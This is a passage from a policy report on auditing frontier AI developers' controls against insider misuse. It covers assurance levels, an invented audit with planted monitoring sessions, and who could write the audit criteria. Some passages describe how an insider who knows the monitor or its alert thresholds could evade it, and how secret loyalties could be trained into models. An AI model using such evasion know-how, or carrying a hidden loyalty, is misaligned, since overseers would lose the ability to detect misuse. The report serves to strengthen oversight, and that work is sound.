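| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, detailed logs, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
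| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. The July visit to OpenAI by METR and Redwood staff was as short as an AAL-1 audit but gave the visitors much deeper access, so it does not fit neatly into the scheme.

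The estimated costs, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A $1 million audit would equal 0.2% of the revenue of a company just large enough to fall under California's main duties.

Brundage and colleagues do not assign levels to particular controls, so the assignments below are illustrations.

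| Control objective | Level it seems to need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person for unrestricted models | AAL-2 | Several months of grants and interviews can show how approval works in practice |
| A record of fine-tuning and other changes | AAL-4 | AAL-3 can reveal major hidden training runs, but a small run may be enough to remove a model's refusals |
| Logged and reviewed internal use | AAL-3 | Coverage can change whenever staff adopt a new tool, so the auditor needs continuous checks |
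| No one person can copy or replace the weights | AAL-3 | The auditor has to find every copy and every permission, and AAL-2 leaves some systems unexamined |

A narrow audit can use a different mix of access from these packages. To examine approvals, for example, an auditor needs the complete access log, which is more than AAL-2 usually provides, but does not need to see inside any model.

AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. This assumption fits insider misuse poorly, because executives speak for the company and are also the insiders Forethought worries about most. AAL-2 may still work against an executive who acts alone, because the administrators and engineers who supply the evidence would be honest. If they fear the executive enough to help conceal the misuse, AAL-2 is probably inadequate, and the levels designed for that situation are not yet available.

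### Scope and frequency

An external auditor may visit once a year. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers also set up internal audit, a function that tests the company's own controls and reports to the board. Brundage and colleagues do not consider this independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own, but internal auditors can test more often and see sensitive material without taking it outside the company.

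Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of an audit into models, the systems around them, and governance. Most of the four control objectives concern systems, which include access controls, logging, monitoring and protection of the weights. Whether a chief executive can override those systems is a governance question, and whether a model has a secret loyalty is a question about the model. Findings about models go out of date fastest, while those about governance last longest and cost least. An audit of governance alone, which a company might prefer for that reason, could confirm that the company has an excellent approval policy but miss a script that bypasses it.

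Internal auditors usually concentrate on the risks the company rates highest. In an illustrative risk register, Gomez and colleagues rate theft of the weights by a state at 15 and internal misuse of an unreleased model at 8. A developer with similar ratings might not audit its insider controls until late in its plan. The board should ask who produced the ratings, because executives may underestimate the risk they themselves pose.

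For frequency, the options run from annual audits, the professional norm for high-risk areas, to automated checks that never stop. Quarterly audits are rare because they take up so much staff time. A one-off review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks. Applied to insider controls, a sensible mix might be:

- Continuous: the search for forbidden permissions, and the comparison of logs with server records.
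- Quarterly: the planted sessions that test whether monitoring detects misuse.
- Annual: reporting lines, executives' powers to override controls, and the independence of approvers.
- After an incident: a one-off review, for example when contractors turn out to have had access to a model outside their work.

Automated checks need auditing too, since an administrator who can edit the script that searches for forbidden permissions can leave himself out of the results.

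### One developer's year

An imaginary developer wants an opinion on its insider controls for 2027 against the four draft criteria in the earlier sections. For fine-tuning, it uses the version of the criterion that requires a reviewer to match every loading of the weights and investigate any that have no match. The auditor has complete logs for the four subjects and otherwise has roughly AAL-2 access. All the figures are invented.

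In December 2026 the auditor tests the design. She follows one access request through the system and finds that an employee whose request is refused can withdraw it, submit it again and draw a new approver. The company fixes this before the period starts on 1 January. Over the next 12 months she gets these results:

| Control objective | Satisfactory result | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for unrestricted models | All 412 grants had a proper approval, and nobody used a model without a grant | Seven grants lasted 31 days instead of 30 |
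| Record of fine-tuning | A random sample of 60 registered jobs contained no errors | Of 240,000 loadings of the weights, 131 had no match, and the company investigated only 128 of those |
| Logged and reviewed use | The monitoring flagged 352 of 400 planted sessions and met its minimums every quarter | Reviewers examined 96 of 12,000 flags a day late |
| Segregated access to weights | All 52 weekly fingerprint checks took place and matched | One storage administrator could also release encryption keys for nine days in March |

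The seven long grants came from software that counted a calendar month instead of 30 days, and nobody used the model on the extra day. The 96 late flags came during a holiday. None was urgent, and all were false alarms. The auditor reports both sets of deviations but does not consider them material.

The storage administrator is a harder case. He gained the power to release keys when someone merged two groups, but the key system's log, which he could not edit, shows that he never used it. The auditor decides that this is not material either, though another auditor could reasonably disagree.

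The three uninvestigated loadings are more serious. They took place on one night in August, on machines that a single engineer ran, and used 60 accelerator-hours. By the time the auditor asks about them, the company has wiped the machines. The engineer says he was testing repaired hardware, which may be true, but 60 accelerator-hours is also enough for a small fine-tuning run. The criterion exists to prevent this uncertainty, so the auditor considers the deviation material.

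The auditor then asks whether the problem is pervasive. The engineer had no power over the access system, the other logs or the deployment of models, and network records show that no large file left his machines that night. The problem therefore seems confined to those hours, so she gives a qualified opinion that the controls met the criteria in all material respects, except that the company did not investigate three loadings of its model weights.

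The developer would have received a clean opinion under the earlier draft on fine-tuning, which required it to match 99% of its computing use to registered jobs. If it used 12,000,000 accelerator-hours in the year and matched 99.7% of them, it would pass, and the 60 hours in August would be 0.0005% of the total. The auditor might never have heard of those hours. Even if she had sampled 25 of the 240,000 loadings, her chance of picking one of the three would have been about 0.03%.

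A stricter criterion could lead to a less favorable opinion. If any forbidden pair of permissions counted as material, however briefly someone held it, the opinion would need a second exception. With material problems in two of the four objectives, some auditors might call the failures pervasive and give an adverse opinion. Criteria should therefore specify in advance which deviations are always material, or the result will depend too much on which auditor the company hires.

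### What a clean opinion would leave unproved

Even if the company had investigated the August loadings, confirmed the hardware test from independent records, and received a clean opinion, insiders might still have misused its models in 2027. The monitoring missed 48 of the 400 planted sessions, and a real insider who knew how it worked could probably evade it more often than the people who wrote the tests did. An approver may have believed a false statement of purpose, or two colleagues may have colluded. A registered fine-tuning job may have included harmful conversations that no reviewer noticed.

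The opinion would also not cover anything that happened before the audit period. If someone in 2026 stole the weights, or trained a secret loyalty into a model the company still uses, every control could have worked perfectly in 2027 without revealing it. At roughly AAL-2, the auditor would not have ruled out deception by management either.

By the time the report came out in early 2028, the company might have new models and different administrators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certification should list the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower level if any of them changes materially. For insider controls, those changes could include a new unrestricted model, a merger of two permission groups, or a chief executive gaining the power to dismiss whoever holds the encryption keys.

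## Who could write the criteria and make developers adopt them

The imaginary developer in the last example agreed to an examination against criteria that no recognised body has issued. Somebody would have to write those criteria, and developers would need a reason to accept them. Both problems became urgent in December 2026, when six American companies promised to hire outside auditors within weeks.

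### Auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He called the accord "morally binding". Its text allows for the steps to be put into law later, but the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

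The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to put in place minimum internal standards for those controls. Companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before putting in place the standards the auditors might be expected to use, and no date is set for the auditors to finish.

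Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but none of the December commitments resolves her objection. Even a well-qualified and independent auditor would need criteria for the controls. If each company writes its own minimum standards, the company with the vaguest wording will again be the hardest to fault.

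The commitments refer to "model safety" and "technical safety controls". A company could reasonably include approval rules for unrestricted models under those headings, or leave them out.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is looser on auditing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and mechanisms for shutting models down. It has no deadlines, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks enforcement power. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. The official text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. Criteria for auditing insider controls could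 fit into the risk management part of that framework. Model evaluations would not help much, because they do not show who inside the company can use a model.

According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These will cover how developers manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but auditors will mostly assess developers against frameworks the developers write themselves.

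### Seven possible authors

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Who decides | Likely time | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICPA criteria | An AICPA committee, after public comment | One to three years | High among auditors, who can presume the criteria suitable |
| Extra criteria in a SOC 2 report | The developer and its auditor, using criteria that someone else published | Months, once the criteria exist | Depends on who wrote them |
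| Private agreement | The developer and named readers, such as an insurer | Weeks or months | Only with those readers |
| Research institute | Its staff and the people they consult | About a year | Depends on expertise, funding and openness |
| Industry body | Its member companies | About a year | Practical knowledge, but an obvious self-interest |
| Government standards body | Officials, usually after consultation | One to three years | A public mandate, if the body is independent |
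| Law | A legislature, often with an agency to fill in details | Two years or more | The highest, and it binds unwilling developers |

The AICPA has shown that it will write criteria for a new subject about as narrow as controls on insiders at frontier developers. In 2025 it published draft criteria for the controls behind stablecoins, which are digital tokens backed by assets and tied to the value of a currency. The Texas Society of CPAs (TXCPA, 2025) commented on the draft and recommended aligning the criteria with existing audit procedures.

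The drawback is that the AICPA moves slowly. It published its draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria in October 2026, and the new version would become mandatory about 14 months later, though Umesh notes that companies could adopt it early. Changes to the attestation standards themselves take longer. Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* describes one set, proposed in February 2026, that would take effect in June 2029.

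An easier way to use the SOC 2 revision is to ask the AICPA to move one phrase into a binding criterion, which anyone can do in writing until 15 January 2027. The phrase, "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", is the most useful existing one on insiders, but it is only in a point of focus, which companies may ignore. The change would not produce criteria for unrestricted models or fine-tuning, but it would oblige every company with a SOC 2 report to consider misuse by its own authorised staff.

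#### The Cloud Security Alliance precedent

A SOC 2 report can also cover criteria that the AICPA did not write. The best-known example is the Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for cloud services. A cloud company asks its auditor to examine its controls against both the trust services criteria and the matrix. Many of the controls overlap, so the auditor can test those once, add tests for the rest, and give an opinion on each set of criteria in a single report.

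A developer could add criteria for insider misuse in the same way, without waiting for an AICPA committee. Its auditor would have to judge whether the added criteria were suitable, and the report would have to cover the internal models that SOC 2 reports can leave out.

The precedent gives less reason to expect customer demand. Cloud customers wanted to know whether their data were safe on a provider's machines, and the matrix gave them a standard list of questions to ask. Few of an AI developer's customers are likely to ask who approved a virologist's access to a model that they will never use.

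#### Private agreements and institutes

Criteria that a developer agrees with the named readers of an audit report would be the quickest to write. A defence ministry might refuse to buy a model unless an auditor had confirmed that no single person could replace its weights, and the ministry and the developer could settle the wording in a few weeks. The public would probably never see the result. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers give assessors non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work. People whom an insider might harm would have no part in the negotiation. But a private agreement is a good way to test a draft criterion.

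The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a more natural choice to write public criteria. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, cofounded this non-profit think tank to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It plans pilot audits but does not intend to audit regularly, so it would not be writing criteria for its own commercial benefit. AVERI also helped to found the group of evaluators that produced AEF-1, a standard that Brundage calls an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*. He wants a more detailed "gold standard" to follow.

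His examples of what the gold standard should settle mostly concern how to conduct audits, such as when auditors should see information about training and whether they should use company laptops. Criteria for insider controls would be an additional project.

AVERI's funding is fairly diverse, with no donor providing a majority, but the donors include an AI insurer and some current and former employees of frontier developers (none of them executives), and several developers have offered free use of their models. An auditor would have to consider these ties when deciding whether AVERI's criteria were free from bias. Publishing a draft, inviting comments and explaining which ones AVERI rejected would help the auditor judge.

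#### Industry and government

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the AI insurer among AVERI's donors, already has a standard, AIUC-1, and accredits the auditors who use it. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has joined with AIUC to offer a combined review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai explains that the review pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The arrangement shows that accountants and AI specialists can divide the work. However, it covers the risk to businesses that use AI agents, and a developer could presumably do well on the review despite weak controls on its own executives.

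Frontier developers could also write criteria together. The payment card networks similarly wrote security rules for shops that take cards. But the networks stood to lose money from careless shops and could stop serving them. A body of AI developers would write rules for its own members, mainly to protect other people.

In the United States, the obvious government body to write the criteria is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its independence is in some doubt because its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Independence matters more for criteria on insider misuse than for most technical standards, because one of the harms Forethought fears is the seizure of political power, and people already in office might be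 among those who benefit.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A non-profit body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage adds that such a body could pay more than the government, which would help it compete with developers for staff.

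Only a law can bind a developer that does not want to take part. Even after passing one, a legislature has to give companies and auditors time to prepare. The Illinois law's audit requirement, for example, starts nearly 18 months after the law's signing. A legislature would do better to leave the details to an agency, since amending a statute to change "30 days" to "14 days" could take a year.

### Who would want the assurance?

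SOC 2 spread because customers asked for it, but much of the harm from insider misuse would fall on people who have no contract with the developer.

Suppose a set of insider controls costs $4 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $5 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit is $10 million a year, so the controls are well worth having. But if the developer, its investors and its customers would bear only a tenth of the loss, the controls are worth $1 million to them, and none of them has a financial reason to insist. If the victims could recover half of their losses from the developer, its own expected saving would be at least $4.5 million and it would want the controls. (These figures are invented.)

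The incentives also differ between the control objectives:

| Group | Objectives it would probably care about | Objectives it might neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | A record of changes, and protection against replaced weights, because an altered model could act against them | Staff use of unrestricted models |
| Investors | Protection against copied weights, because these are among the company's most valuable assets | Misuse that does not become public |
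| Insurers | Whatever could lead to a claim under the policy | Losses that the policy excludes or that exceed its limit |
| Government buyers | Protection against secret loyalties, especially in military systems | Models that they do not buy |
| Regulators | All four, in principle | Harm outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk |

Insurers look promising because a liability policy pays for harm to third parties. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that sell to the state. An insurer could then offer a lower premium to a developer with a good audit report. But policy limits weaken insurers' incentive to do this. In the example above, an insurer whose policy paid at most $500 million would save only $1 million a year from the controls. Liability policies also often exclude deliberate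 wrongdoing by the insured company, and a court may treat a chief executive's acts as the company's own. Insurers might therefore have little interest in controls on company leaders, the insiders Forethought worries about most.

Government buyers have a stronger reason to insist on audits, and they spend enough to influence developers. A defence ministry that bought a model with a secret loyalty could lose far more than the price of the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits part of government procurement, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. The contract would have to cover the developer's whole process, because a secret loyalty could enter through an internal model that helped train the one being sold.

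Rival developers may also want assurance about one another. Brundage thinks it would help if competitors could trust that they all follow common standards, so that nobody gets ahead by cutting corners. A company that slows its researchers by requiring approvals would prefer its rivals to do the same. This gives developers some reason to support common criteria even if they would not adopt them alone.

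Customers and investors will probably pay for assurance about altered and stolen weights. Demand for assurance about unrestricted models and monitored staff use will have to come mainly from regulators, government buyers or liability rules.

### Fixed results, open methods

People often object that AI changes too fast for any criteria to keep up. By the time a committee agrees on a rule for logging conversations, staff may be giving most of their work to agents that run for days. Companies may then keep following the old rule because an auditor checks it. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or lag behind the industry.

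One answer is to revise the criteria more often. Sensiba, an audit firm, notes that AIUC-1 changes every quarter. But a Type II examination may cover a year, and an auditor could not sensibly measure January's controls against rules published in October. The criteria would need dated editions, with one edition applying throughout each audit period.

It would also help to write criteria that fix the result and leave the method open. The earlier draft on unrestricted models has the access system pick an approver at random. A version that fixes only the result might be (again as an illustration):

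> Throughout the period, nobody could use an unrestricted model unless someone they could neither choose nor influence had approved the stated purpose.

A company could meet this with random selection, an outside approver or a method nobody has thought of yet. The auditor would check the design and then use several accounts, including an executive's, to try to get access without proper approval. The draft on monitoring already works partly this way, since it requires the company to flag 80% of planted sessions but does not specify how.

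An auditor must be able to observe the result, which rules out "no insider misused a model". Results such as "the attempt failed" or "the monitor flagged the session" are less ambitious but much easier to test.

Leaving methods open also gives auditors more to disagree about, such as whether a colleague from the next team is beyond the requester's influence. The AICPA partly addresses this problem by pairing short binding criteria with longer points of focus that it can update more often. Essential requirements, such as the approver's independence, still belong in the binding criteria.

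### Secrecy, weak authors and bad timing

Published criteria might help wrongdoers, but they can reveal less than reports, for which Delaney and colleagues proposed their confidential annex because of a similar worry. An employee who reads that an independent reviewer must examine every alert within two working days learns little that he could not learn at work. The monitor's settings, the planted sessions and the auditor's list of weaknesses are much more sensitive, and those can go in an annex for the auditor and the regulator.

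If a company reviewed only people with four or more alerts, a careful insider who read that threshold in the published criteria would know when to stop. The company could keep the threshold in the annex, but the staff who run the monitor would still know it, so the control should not depend on its secrecy. Only so much of a criterion can be withheld anyway, because people who use an attestation report must be able to obtain the criteria behind it.

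Developers should help write the criteria, because few other people know how a training cluster is run or which approvals would halt research. But the frameworks they have written under state laws give good reason to suspect that they would write weak criteria. They could supply facts and test drafts while a body they do not control decides the wording. The draft SL5 standard, which had help from developers' engineers, leaves each company to decide which operations on the weights need two people. An outsider should make that sort of choice. Auditors' influence on the criteria also needs watching, because a firm paid by the developer may prefer criteria that its clients can pass, and audit firms in general gain from criteria that require a lot of auditing.

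The last objection, that it is too early to write criteria, applies mainly to numerical thresholds. Nobody knows what detection rate a good monitor can reach against a careful insider, or how many unexplained loadings of the weights a well-run company should expect in a month. A committee that guessed might set a figure that is impossible to meet, or one so easy that it gives false comfort. There is little reason to delay requiring a second person's approval or separating the power to copy weights from control of the keys, because other fields have used such rules for decades.

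For the uncertain parts, developers could begin with agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant reports counts and gives no opinion. An accountant could plant 100 test sessions at each of several companies and report how many the monitors flagged, or count how many times weights were loaded without a matching registered job. After a year or two, a committee would have figures to use in setting a minimum. The six companies that signed the White House accord could ask their new auditors to start in 2027.
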